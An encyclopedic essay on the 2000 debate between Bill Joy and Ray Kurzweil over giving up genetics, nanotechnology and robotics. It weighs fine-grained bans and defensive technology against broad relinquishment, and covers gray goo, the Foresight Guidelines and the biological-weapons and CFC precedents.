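# Fine-Grained Relinquishment and Defensive Technology as the Alternative to Broad Restraint

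## The 2000 dispute over giving up dangerous technologies

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. The American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed it for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He included in robotics machines at least as intelligent as people. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied, as did several nanotechnologists around the Foresight Institute, a research organization in California. They argued that people should give up only the few applications or designs that are dangerous in themselves and continue the rest of each field. Kurzweil called this fine-grained relinquishment, as distinct from broad relinquishment, which gives up a whole field. They also argued that defenses should be ready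 before anyone could use the technology to attack.

Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was still its chief scientist. He had also played a large part in the early development of the BSD Unix operating system, and in 1997 President Clinton had named him co-chairman of a White House advisory committee on information technology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, attributed the stir over the essay to Joy's standing, since its warnings were not entirely new. Brown and Duguid, who thought Joy had left social forces out of his forecast, still introduced him as "no luddite".

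Kurzweil was one source of the alarm. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast computers that would exceed human intelligence, and Joy dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil at a conference and heard him argue with the philosopher John Searle in the hotel bar. The ideas about nanotechnology came mostly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who presented them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson that year. Joy had attended one of the institute's conferences in 1989. The two camps therefore knew some of each other's work, although the nanotechnologists complained that Joy had read too little of theirs.

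### What Joy asked for

Joy granted that GNR could bring great benefits but judged the three fields too dangerous to handle. He wanted people everywhere to hold back from technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought the experience of the atomic scientists of the 1940s proved that a research program can take on a momentum of its own and that the people inside it have to take personal responsibility early. *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000), a newspaper account from that October, described Joy's essay as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy later suggested that scientists should assess technologies for their dangers and refuse to work on those that could cause harm.

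Joy's phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" could, on its own, mean a handful of designs or three entire sciences. His critics took him to mean the sciences, and his dispute with Kurzweil depends on that reading.

Joy feared these fields more than nuclear weapons, which could already destroy most of civilization, partly because of who could make the weapons. A nuclear bomb takes scarce materials, complex engineering and a great deal of money, so only governments could build one. Joy expected a weapon made from genes, or later from nanomachines, to require far less, so that a small group or a single person could build one. He illustrated this with *The White Plague*, a novel in which a mad scientist creates a virus capable of wiping out humanity.

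The other part is that a self-replicator (any organism, program or hypothetical machine that copies itself) keeps multiplying after its maker has lost control of it, whereas a bomb explodes once. A small release can therefore do enormous damage. Joy told an interviewer that a nation, company, group or individual could start a disaster, whether with good intentions, with bad ones or by accident.

In Kurzweil's summary, Joy expected three dangers to arrive in sequence. The first, genetically altered pathogens, would come soon because college laboratories would be able to make them. Self-replicating nanomachines, a kind of "non-biological cancer", would follow some decades later. Any survivors would then face robots that matched and eventually surpassed human intelligence, with no guarantee that they would stay friendly.

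### Self-replication, molecular nanotechnology and gray goo

Self-replicators are powerful because their numbers double. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine floating in a bottle of chemicals and building a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The two machines then build two more, and the four build another four. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, enough for just over 68 billion machines (2³⁶). If the chemicals lasted, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, but the bottle would run dry long before then.

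Some bacteria already copy themselves at a speed similar to the one in this example. The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) put the generation time of the fastest bacteria at 15 to 20 minutes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Their spread is limited because each kind can digest only certain forms of matter and needs the right temperature and acidity. Drexler worried about a replicator without those limits.

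Such a replicator would be a product of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines. *Looking Forward*, a popular introduction from the Foresight Institute, describes an automated factory with conveyor belts, stampers and swinging robot arms, a million times smaller than a real one and a million times faster. Drexler used the term "assemblers" for the tiny machines that do the building. An assembler that can build almost anything to instructions could presumably build another assembler, so the proposal about manufacturing led to an argument about self-replication.

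Gray goo is the hypothetical case in which self-replicating nanomachines escape control and consume the biosphere. Drexler described it in 1986 as artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in days. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Freitas preferred the term global ecophagy and explained why the machines would consume living things. The nanomachines in Drexler's designs consist largely of carbon in diamond-like structures. Living matter is about 23 percent carbon by weight and holds chemical energy that could power the machines, while ordinary rock contains little carbon and hardly any usable energy.

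A gray goo machine would be hard to build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) reproduces a list of five capabilities that the machine would have to combine in one tiny package: a means of moving about, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, complete blueprints and computers to interpret them, a metabolism that breaks random chemicals down into simple feedstock, and equipment to turn that feedstock into new machines. A fabricator inside a nanoscale factory has only the last of these and would become inert if removed from the factory. Freitas had already written in April 2000 that a machine able to consume the biosphere was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone and would take long, purposeful effort. Nanotechnologists were therefore starting to worry less about a careless laboratory and more about a malicious builder.

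Neither self-replicating nanomachines nor strong AI, Kurzweil's term for artificial intelligence at or above the human level, existed in 2000. The self-replicators that did exist were living organisms, which genetic engineers could alter, and computer viruses. Kurzweil thought nanotechnological replicators were at least one decade away and probably more than two. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange published the following January, Kurzweil (2001) reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that they would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. Not all chemists agreed. Between 2001 and 2003, Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, publicly argued against Drexler that physical principles make assemblers impossible. The molecular nanotechnology that Joy and Kurzweil debated still does not exist.

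### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's main answer to Joy appeared in the trade paper *Interactive Week* on October 23, 2000, and a shorter version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in 2001. Kurzweil was an optimist, but he conceded a lot to Joy. He shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies, and he wrote that at public events he often ended up defending Joy against commentators who thought the scenarios were impossible.

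Kurzweil took Joy's dangers seriously because of his general view of technical progress. People tend to assume that the current pace of change will continue, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. He believed that the pace itself grows exponentially, so forecasters expect far too little of the next few decades, even though they expect too much of the next few years because they leave out practical details. He estimated that the rate of fundamental change was doubling about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. These figures rest on Kurzweil's own model of technological history, and few of his readers would have accepted them as measurements. If progress is that fast, Joy's dangers are real and fairly near, and so are cures for cancer and other diseases.

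Kurzweil's January 2001 exchange with Michael Dertouzos of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science shows how unusual this combination was. Dertouzos also rejected relinquishment, but because he thought nobody could tell where a technology was heading. He said there was no basis for asserting either that machine intelligence would come or that it would not. Kurzweil called this skepticism shortsighted. He answered that every college biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make self-replicating pathogens, and that one can recognize this danger without foreseeing everything else biotechnology will do.

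Kurzweil therefore could not oppose relinquishment by denying the dangers, and he did not object to every form of it. He wrote that he and Joy agreed that technology will and should progress and that its dark side needs active attention. Any disagreement was over "the granularity of relinquishment", by which he meant how large a piece of technology people should give up at once. He distinguished three levels.

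The broadest level of relinquishment is to give up technology altogether. Kurzweil attributed this position to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had waged a bombing campaign against industrial society and whose writings Joy had quoted in *Wired*. Kurzweil thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible.

A society could also give up only the fields it considers too dangerous, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil took this to be Joy's position and called it untenable, chiefly because so many separate projects lead toward nanotechnology and a ban would drive the work underground.

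Kurzweil supported relinquishment at the narrowest level, that of specified applications. One of his examples was a guideline, then under discussion at the Foresight Institute, that nanotechnologists not develop physical entities able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating machines that carry their own codes for replication. Under nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture," such machines would have to obtain those codes from a secure central server. A laboratory that followed both rules could continue developing nanoscale medicine or materials. Both examples come from nanotechnology, however. In the October article, Kurzweil named no genetics experiment or kind of AI that he would give up, so he had not yet specified what the principle would rule out in two of Joy's three fields.

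### Prohibition and defense

Kurzweil did not expect narrow prohibitions to be enough. He also called for regulatory oversight, computer-assisted police surveillance, and technology-specific "immune" responses, which would counter a replicator roughly as a body counters an infection. He was encouraged by the record of defenses against computer viruses. His alternative to Joy's proposal was therefore to forbid a few designs and race to build defenses against anyone who built them anyway.

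In 2000, Kurzweil described the prohibitions far more precisely than the defenses. Max More, a philosopher and leading figure of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, explained how the two fit together. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dated May 7, More credited Kurzweil with the idea of fine-grained relinquishment, which must therefore have been circulating months before the *Interactive Week* article. More wrote that safe designs and ethical guidelines can reduce the risk of accidents among developers willing to follow them. He argued that less cautious or less benevolent developers will refuse, so open societies have to develop the advanced technologies and the defenses before they do.

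More was much harsher than Kurzweil about Joy's proposal. He called global relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", put its chance of success at practically zero, and compared a one-sided version to unilateral disarmament. He would not have thought relinquishment the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the free search for knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits above mere survival. Kurzweil's case in *Interactive Week* does not depend on that ranking, so a reader who puts survival first could accept it.

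### From opponents to co-authors

Joy was not persuaded at first, objecting late in 2000 that a shield against runaway nanomachines would be too dangerous to deploy. But in an interview for the December 2003 issue of *Wired*, which Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* relayed with approval, he said that the technologies would not stop themselves and that it was necessary to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle took this as a belated admission that defenders should move first. One sentence from an interview is weak evidence that Joy had dropped relinquishment, but it fits his critics' strategy better than it fits a ban on whole fields.

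Drexler's emphasis also changed. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper arguing that nanoscale factories do not need free-living replicators. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced the paper as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear". Drexler said that year he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

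The biological danger, by then the nearest on Joy's list, brought the two opponents together. In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy (2005) criticized the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people, in a joint *New York Times* article, *A recipe for destruction*. They asked for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications and, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against new viral threats, natural or man-made. Joy had now endorsed both a crash program of defense and a narrow restraint, since the genome of one virus is a very small part of genetics.

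## Why Kurzweil held that whole fields cannot be given up

Kurzweil's agreement with Joy in 2005 did not extend to giving up whole sciences. Between 2000 and 2006 he made much the same case against broad relinquishment in magazines, before Congress and at an online summit, often reusing the same sentences. He gave five reasons. A field such as nanotechnology is too entangled with the rest of technology to remove. Giving it up would forfeit cures and relief from poverty. Those who abstained would lose out to competitors. A ban would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible, and only a totalitarian system could enforce it.

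Kurzweil called broad relinquishment "untenable", but his premises support different conclusions. Complete entanglement would make it impossible, and a need for tyranny would make it impossible for a free society. Lost cures and lost markets only make it a sacrifice, and people sometimes make large sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe. If bans drive the work underground, broad relinquishment is self-defeating because it leaves the world in more danger than no ban would.

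### Entanglement

In October 2000 Kurzweil called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturization in all of technology. In testimony to the science committee of the House of Representatives, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) estimated that electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each linear dimension, so that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He said the field was advancing "on hundreds of fronts", through small steps that were each harmless. If he was right, a regulator would have no central laboratory to close and no obvious moment to step in.

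Kurzweil also drew support from a passage by Kaczynski, who wrote that medicine cannot progress without chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, or without a rich society to supply the equipment. Kurzweil thought this description correct and disagreed with Kaczynski only over whether the benefits outweigh the harms. But Kaczynski also denied in the same passage that anyone can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, which is what fine-grained relinquishment tries to do. Kurzweil therefore needs a middle position, in which whole fields are inseparable from one another but particular designs can be separated from their fields. That is plausible, since a chemist can refuse to make nerve gas and remain a chemist, but it is a further claim that he did not argue for.

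The word "nanotechnology" also had two meanings in his argument. In the testimony it covered any technology whose key features measure less than about 100 nanometers, which already included electronics, but Joy feared self-replicating machines. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil acknowledged that electronics had not yet produced structures able to assemble other similar structures, which he called an essential step, and he expected the most important breakthroughs around 2025. That date has passed, and chips have kept shrinking, but the assembler still does not exist. Nobody could have stopped the shrinking of electronics, but so far it has not led to the machine Joy feared. If building such a machine would take a long and deliberate effort of its own, as Freitas thought gray goo would, a ban could target that effort.

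Even a trend that runs through the whole economy can have a bottleneck. Kurzweil's own example of an unstoppable process depends at its leading edge on one supplier. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the advanced photolithography machines that print the smallest chip features. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. Nielsen thinks a rival could eventually copy the machines but might need well over a decade. He also found that industry insiders disagreed about why the monopoly exists, so it would be unwise to count on a similar one in the next dangerous technology.

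Joy had seen part of the difficulty himself. In *Wired* (2000) he wrote that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, whereas nuclear technologies more or less did in 1945. He added that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder a ban is to verify. This is also a difficulty for Kurzweil, because inspectors enforcing a ban on self-replicating designs would have to work out what a legal nanotechnology laboratory is building, rather than just find the laboratory, as they would under a ban on all nanotechnology.

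### What a ban would cost

Kurzweil began his moral argument to Congress with the year 1800, when human life expectancy was 37 years and most people lived with poverty, hard labor and disease. A person from that time would think it mad to live beside nuclear arsenals, yet hardly anyone alive in 2000 would have chosen to live in 1800 instead. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and more effective AIDS treatments, and Kurzweil expected enormous gains against cancer. He asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that society was canceling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had argued that the world had enough wealth and technological capability and should not pursue more. Kurzweil replied that McKibben was ignoring the suffering that remained, and in 2006 he called an excess of restrictions "ethically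 unjustified".

The argument is much stronger for genetics, where some treatments already existed, than for molecular nanotechnology. Kurzweil told Congress that nanotechnology would make almost any product for pennies per pound, but the factories that would do this were as hypothetical as the replicators.

Whether a ban is worth the lost benefits depends on the size of the danger, and Kurzweil's own estimate does not help his case. Joy quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a chance of failure of nearly one half. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy also cited, put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. If the risk is that high, almost anyone who cares about survival would accept a long delay in medicine for a ban that removed the danger. The lost benefits are a decisive objection only if a ban would fail to remove the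 danger, and Kurzweil needs his other premises to show that it would.

Kurzweil also objected on competitive grounds. He described the converging technologies as "roads paved with gold" and said that relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". The Foresight Institute's guidelines on molecular nanotechnology include a similar argument about military competition. Participants in the February 1999 workshop that produced the guidelines worried that if governments added the technology to weapons treaties, only the United States and other rule-following nations would be at a disadvantage.

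This is an argument against abstaining alone. When every competitor abstains, none falls behind, which is why rivals negotiate treaties. But the premise also implies that treaty members will be tempted to cheat, and that the temptation will grow with the value of the forbidden technology.

"Suicide" is too strong as a general rule. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, estimates that some countries do without it at a net cost of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and that thousands or tens of thousands of people die each year as a result, yet those countries have survived. The deaths do support Kurzweil's point about forgone benefits, since they show that people can die when a society turns down a valuable technology.

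Nielsen finds it plausible that public opposition stopped or considerably delayed some types of nuclear technology with large commercial potential, though it did not stop nuclear power altogether. Opponents mostly did this by raising the cost of development until companies gave up, rather than through a direct legal ban. Nielsen argues that public sentiment can greatly change a technology's commercial potential, which is his answer to the objection that a technology too expensive to develop has no such potential to resist. If he is right, the economic imperative that Kurzweil treated as a force of nature is partly a product of policy.

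Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a second example. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century and lists it among the technologies that people have resisted. But most of that value lies in the future, so no government has yet felt the full temptation to use it. Electricity has other sources, but a country that gave up all of genetics or all of nanotechnology would find it harder to buy a substitute, and its losses could grow every year.

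### Displacement

Kurzweil argued that bans would push work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. It would be continued by less stable and less responsible people, such as terrorists, who would then have what he called in 2000 "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Defenders would also lose the knowledge they need. In 2003 he told Congress that giving up broad areas of knowledge would be the surest way to prevent the development of defensive technologies. *Open the Future*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that people who wish to do harm will get the technologies however hard others try to restrict access, while open publication would let millions of people look for dangerous flaws.

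These are all empirical claims, since forbidden work does not necessarily continue or succeed. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives reasons to expect that it often will not. Innovation needs an educated population, the rule of law, available capital, the prospect of profit and a culture that encourages it, and countries that flout international norms usually cannot attract it. Copying is far easier, because the designs and skills already exist and the benefits are plain. The essay concludes that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Joy similarly wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and cannot be taken back once they are out.

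Kurzweil's premises are also in tension here. If nanotechnology requires progress on hundreds of fronts and the equipment of a rich, advanced society, a few fugitives in a hidden laboratory are unlikely to achieve it. They become dangerous when neighboring fields stay legal and they can buy most of what they need. The displacement argument therefore works best for technologies that need little equipment and build on published knowledge. In 2000, genetics fit that description better than nanotechnology did. In his February 2004 *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) said that a routine college bioengineering laboratory already had the means and knowledge to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If he was right, a ban on genetics would have come too late to prevent the invention and could at most have stopped people from copying it.

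### Two prohibitions in practice

Joy's favorite precedent was the renunciation of biological weapons. President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive program on November 25, 1969, and Joy called this unilateral decision a "shining example of relinquishment". According to Joy, the United States had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so developing them would arm rogue nations and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then extended the renunciation to other countries.

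The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its offensive biological weapons program when it signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The program had begun in the 1920s, became the largest and most sophisticated that any country ever ran, and continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build the new program to about the time of Nixon's announcement and says that powerful new biotechnologies such as recombinant DNA were to drive it. Cheating let the Soviet Union move ahead while the side that kept its word gave up its weapons, which is close to what Kurzweil predicted for broad bans.

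The Soviet case only partly fits Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil had terrorists in mind, but the cheater here was the government of a superpower, with institutes and a budget. The Soviet program was also about fifty years old when the ban came, so the ban did not create it, and it is hard to say whether the convention made it any larger. The convention was also unusually easy to break. According to CISSM, a center for security studies at the University of Maryland, Britain proposed a draft that prohibited research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence about a prohibition that nobody could check, but weaker evidence about prohibitions in general.

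The Biological Weapons Convention also did not take tools away from defenders. It prohibited the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of weapons, but microbiology continued and work on vaccines remained legal. In the terms of the 2000 debate, it was much closer to fine-grained relinquishment than to giving up a whole field. Kurzweil can say that the defenders at least kept their science. But he cannot treat the Soviet program as evidence only against broad bans, because the Soviet Union evaded a narrow one.

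Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the counterexample. They were a commercial success, and Nielsen notes that they replaced ammonia in refrigerators partly because they were safer in the home. But they also rise into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end their production. Some of the business did go underground. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries during the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising again for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Illegal trade and production never came close to replacing the legal industry, and the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere has continued to decline.

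This ban was easier than a ban on GNR would be. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, so abstaining was far from suicidal. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air, without needing access to factories, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. The prohibition was again narrow, since people went on making refrigerators. The ban shows that forbidden work does not always escape on a scale that defeats a prohibition, but not that governments could have closed down a science.

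### The 99.99 percent ban

The Foresight Institute's guidelines, drafted by a group that included Drexler and Merkle, state that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of molecular nanotechnology, but that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development and deployment to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. The group thought there were reasonable arguments both for and against a treaty, but did not collectively endorse one.

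How much the last 0.01 percent matters depends on how harm grows with the number of breaches. Two illegal CFC factories add twice as much chlorine to the upper atmosphere as one, so a ban that stops 99.99 percent of production prevents about 99.99 percent of the harm. If there is no defense against gray goo, the first breach causes all the harm, no matter how many other laboratories obeyed the ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this contrast in 2002, using ozone-destroying chemicals and destructive nanobots as his examples.

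A leaky ban can't protect permanently against a terminal danger, but it can delay it. Suppose that *n* groups are working on a replicator and that each has an independent chance *p* of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 groups and a 1 percent chance for each, success in the first year is practically certain. A ban that stops all but one of them cuts the chance to 1 percent a year, or about 40 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. These numbers are invented, and *p* would not stay constant. The last group would work without colleagues or open journals, which should lower its chances, but progress in legal fields would raise them every year. On Kurzweil's forecasts, the delay would be short.

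Nielsen defends partial bans by comparing them to the locks on his house, which will not stop a determined burglar but still leave him considerably better off. The comparison suits dangers whose harm accumulates, since a householder can survive one burglary. Against a danger that would be fatal the first time, a partial ban helps only if someone uses the extra time, for example to build a defense. Kurzweil's best argument against broad relinquishment is that a ban on all nanotechnology would also forbid the research needed to defend against it, so the extra time would be wasted. Governments could exempt defensive research, but then they would no longer be giving up the whole field.

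The guidelines' drafters accepted imperfect enforcement of their own rules. They hoped that later versions might become legally enforceable, admitted that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect", and thought that unpredictable inspections with swift penalties might still deter violators. If evasion is enough to defeat a treaty, it should defeat the guidelines too. The drafters avoided this conclusion by assuming that moderate rules attract fewer evaders. They expected most nations to accept reasonable restrictions and warned that others would ignore restrictions that seemed excessive, which would increase the risk. Biologists had continued to submit their recombinant DNA experiments for review even where it was optional, and the drafters thought that moral repugnance might have held back biological weapons even though they are easy to make. Both examples suggest that the number of evaders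 depends partly on whether people think the rule is fair.

### Whether enforcement requires a totalitarian state

The last premise is missing from Kurzweil's article of October 2000. In 2003 he told Congress that nobody could relinquish nanotechnology without relinquishing essentially all technology, which would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". In 2004 he extended the point to all three GNR technologies and wrote that stopping them was "not feasible, at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". With that qualification he granted that a sufficiently oppressive government might succeed, so his argument was that broad relinquishment would be intolerable rather than strictly impossible.

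The premise depends on two of the others. A state would have to police all technology only if nanotechnology were inseparable from the rest, and the bottleneck in chipmaking is a reason to doubt that. It would have to police everyone perfectly only if a single violation made a ban useless. Imperfect enforcement is enough for a government that wants a delay of some decades, and *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites nuclear power and geoengineering as technologies that existing institutions have held back for a long time. Neither case involved a determined group building the technology in secret, though, and the restraint on nuclear power covers only some countries. The two cases are evidence that free societies can slow a technology down, but Joy needed more than that if one breach would be fatal.

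To enforce relinquishment, Joy proposed a verification regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale". It would cover computer networks as well as laboratories and include new protections for companies' trade secrets. Scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and report violators even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy expected people to strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

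Kurzweil's alternative also requires surveillance. The surveillance he proposed had already begun. In 2000 he observed that intelligence agencies were scanning a substantial flow of telephone conversations for key words. His narrow prohibitions would forbid less, but the police would still have to find the one group secretly building a replicator among many legal laboratories with similar equipment, and missing that group would be safe only if the defenses worked.

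## What fine-grained relinquishment would have forbidden, and how

Kurzweil took his main example of a narrow prohibition from the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, the most detailed rules to come from his side of the dispute. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and others drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led most of the later revisions. The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when the essay came out, according to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006). They invited Joy to a session on the draft in May 2000, and he made several suggestions. The first public version, 3.7, followed in June.

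### A ban on one capability

The central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." A laboratory would break it by building a machine that could copy itself outdoors, even if the machine stayed indoors. Replicators that work only under artificial conditions would stay legal, and so would the rest of molecular nanotechnology.

The guidelines were less strict about evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories, which they only "discouraged". This is a weak point, because a replicator that mutates and survives might eventually acquire the ability that the central rule forbids.

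The Foresight Institute document also separates the products of nanotechnology from the tools that make them. Anyone could have products that did not endanger global security, but only responsible developers could have the tools. Freitas and Merkle explain why this would do little harm to medicine. A medical device does not need to copy itself inside the body, because a factory can make it, a doctor can inject it, and it can be removed afterwards. It would also be smaller and simpler without the machinery for self-replication. Kurzweil's complaint that broad relinquishment would cancel cures therefore does not apply to the narrow rule.

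The lawyer Martine Rothblatt turned the Guidelines into a flowchart in *Alternative Models for Managing Self-Replicating Nanotechnology* (2006). Under the flowchart, a technology that does not replicate is acceptable if it is ecologically healthy and does not threaten national security. A replicating technology needs a controlled environment, audits of where its machines have been and what they have done, and an ethical operator. The flowchart is slightly stricter than the Guidelines, which say only that replicating systems "should" generate audit trails.

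Some of the nanotechnologists wanted a law. In 2000, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with "autonomous foraging replicators" made of nonbiological hardware. He exempted living organisms, which had their own rules, and computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. By 2004, Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international sanctions against anyone who built a replicator that was not "inherently safe". They defined an inherently safe replicator as one that cannot survive mutation or evolve, and that does not consume living things or compete with them for resources.

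### The built-in safeguards

The best-known safeguard is the broadcast architecture. The assembler that Drexler proposed in 1986 carried a complete plan of itself, as a living cell does. Freitas and Merkle describe storing the plan outside the machine, in one central computer, preferably a large one under direct human control. That computer decodes the plan into a small set of simple instructions and sends them to all the tiny constructors at once, for example as pressure waves. The constructors can build copies of themselves or other products, depending on the instructions. Each one carries out an instruction as it arrives and keeps no record of the whole plan, so it stops working when the broadcast stops.

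Under this design, a constructor that escapes the factory stops receiving instructions and cannot reproduce. Developers would also have a commercial reason to adopt the design. The constructor is easier to build because it needs no memory for the plans and little of the equipment to interpret them, and developers could quickly switch it to a new product. Because the safeguard would save them money, it would need much less policing than one that costs them money.

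In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, and that this is one way nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology. He was right about whole organisms, whose cells contain their own replication codes. But something similar happens inside a cell. Freitas and Merkle point out that the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without storing the plans.

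A second safeguard, besides the broadcast architecture, is to make the machine depend on a single artificial fuel, or on an artificial "vitamin", that exists in no natural environment. An escaped replicator would then run out of something it cannot find or make, even if it carried the full set of plans that the broadcast architecture withholds. Reynolds compares this with the "biological containment" that genetic engineers use, in which the organism cannot survive outside the laboratory. The safeguard works only if the vitamin is absent from nature and the machine cannot change so that it no longer needs it.

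Encrypted blueprints are meant to prevent such changes. In an ordinary gene, a change of one letter usually alters at most one building block of a protein, and the organism often survives to pass the change on. Evolution depends on these small errors. The drafters wanted any replicator that carried its own plans to store them in encrypted form, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole plan when the machine decoded it. The faulty copy could build nothing and would leave no descendants. But encryption would not slow down an escaped replicator that copied itself accurately.

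The encryption rule also shows that the Guidelines were more permissive than Kurzweil's proposal. They allowed for machines that carry enough information to describe their own manufacture, whereas he suggested banning them.

The drafters also hoped that encrypted instructions would discourage piracy. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle reproduce, found this the most interesting idea in the document. He asked whether cells had ever evolved encryption to stop viruses, which constantly hijack their machinery.

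A termination date limits how long a machine can run, but its value depends on how fast the machine copies itself. A population that doubles every *τ* seconds can reach 2^(*T*/*τ*) machines in a lifetime of *T* seconds. Drexler's imaginary replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so a limit of one day still allows 86 doublings, or nearly 10²⁶ machines if the raw materials lasted. A date is useful for clearing away slow or stray machines but hardly restrains a fast replicator. Reynolds mentions a limit on the number of generations, which would be much tighter. If every round of copying lowered a counter in both parent and offspring, and the machines stopped after ten rounds, one machine could become at most 1,024.

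Designers could also route control signals through the whole device, so that no part would work if someone cut it out. Audit trails record what a system has copied. They don't prevent copying, but investigators could use them to notice unauthorized copies and trace them to an owner.

### Enforcement

In June 2000 nobody was obliged to follow the Guidelines. They favored self-regulation wherever possible and called for the "minimum necessary legal environment". They proposed insurance discounts for developers who certified their compliance. Developers would have to be willing to regulate themselves before they could obtain advanced forms of the technology, and the ability to develop molecular manufacturing would go, whenever possible, only to those who had agreed to use the Guidelines. Companies and governments that refused would have poorer access to patents, technology and markets. People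 who misused the technology, accidentally or deliberately, would face legal liability and in some cases prosecution.

Withholding technology from groups that have not signed the Guidelines works only if a signatory develops it first. A signatory that built the first molecular factory could refuse to share the design, but if an outsider built it first, the signatories would have little to withhold.

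In May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. A requirement is stronger than a discount, which developers can ignore while they keep working. Insurers would have their own reasons to inspect laboratories, and would charge careless ones more or turn them away. The drafters likewise compared their proposals to car insurance. But insurance works best for accidents that an insurer can afford. No insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere, or survive it, so premiums would not reflect the danger that worried Joy most.

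For later versions, the drafters listed laboratory certification, random open inspections, pressure from professional societies, and stiff penalties. They did not endorse a treaty, and the problem of the last 0.01 percent also applies to their rules.

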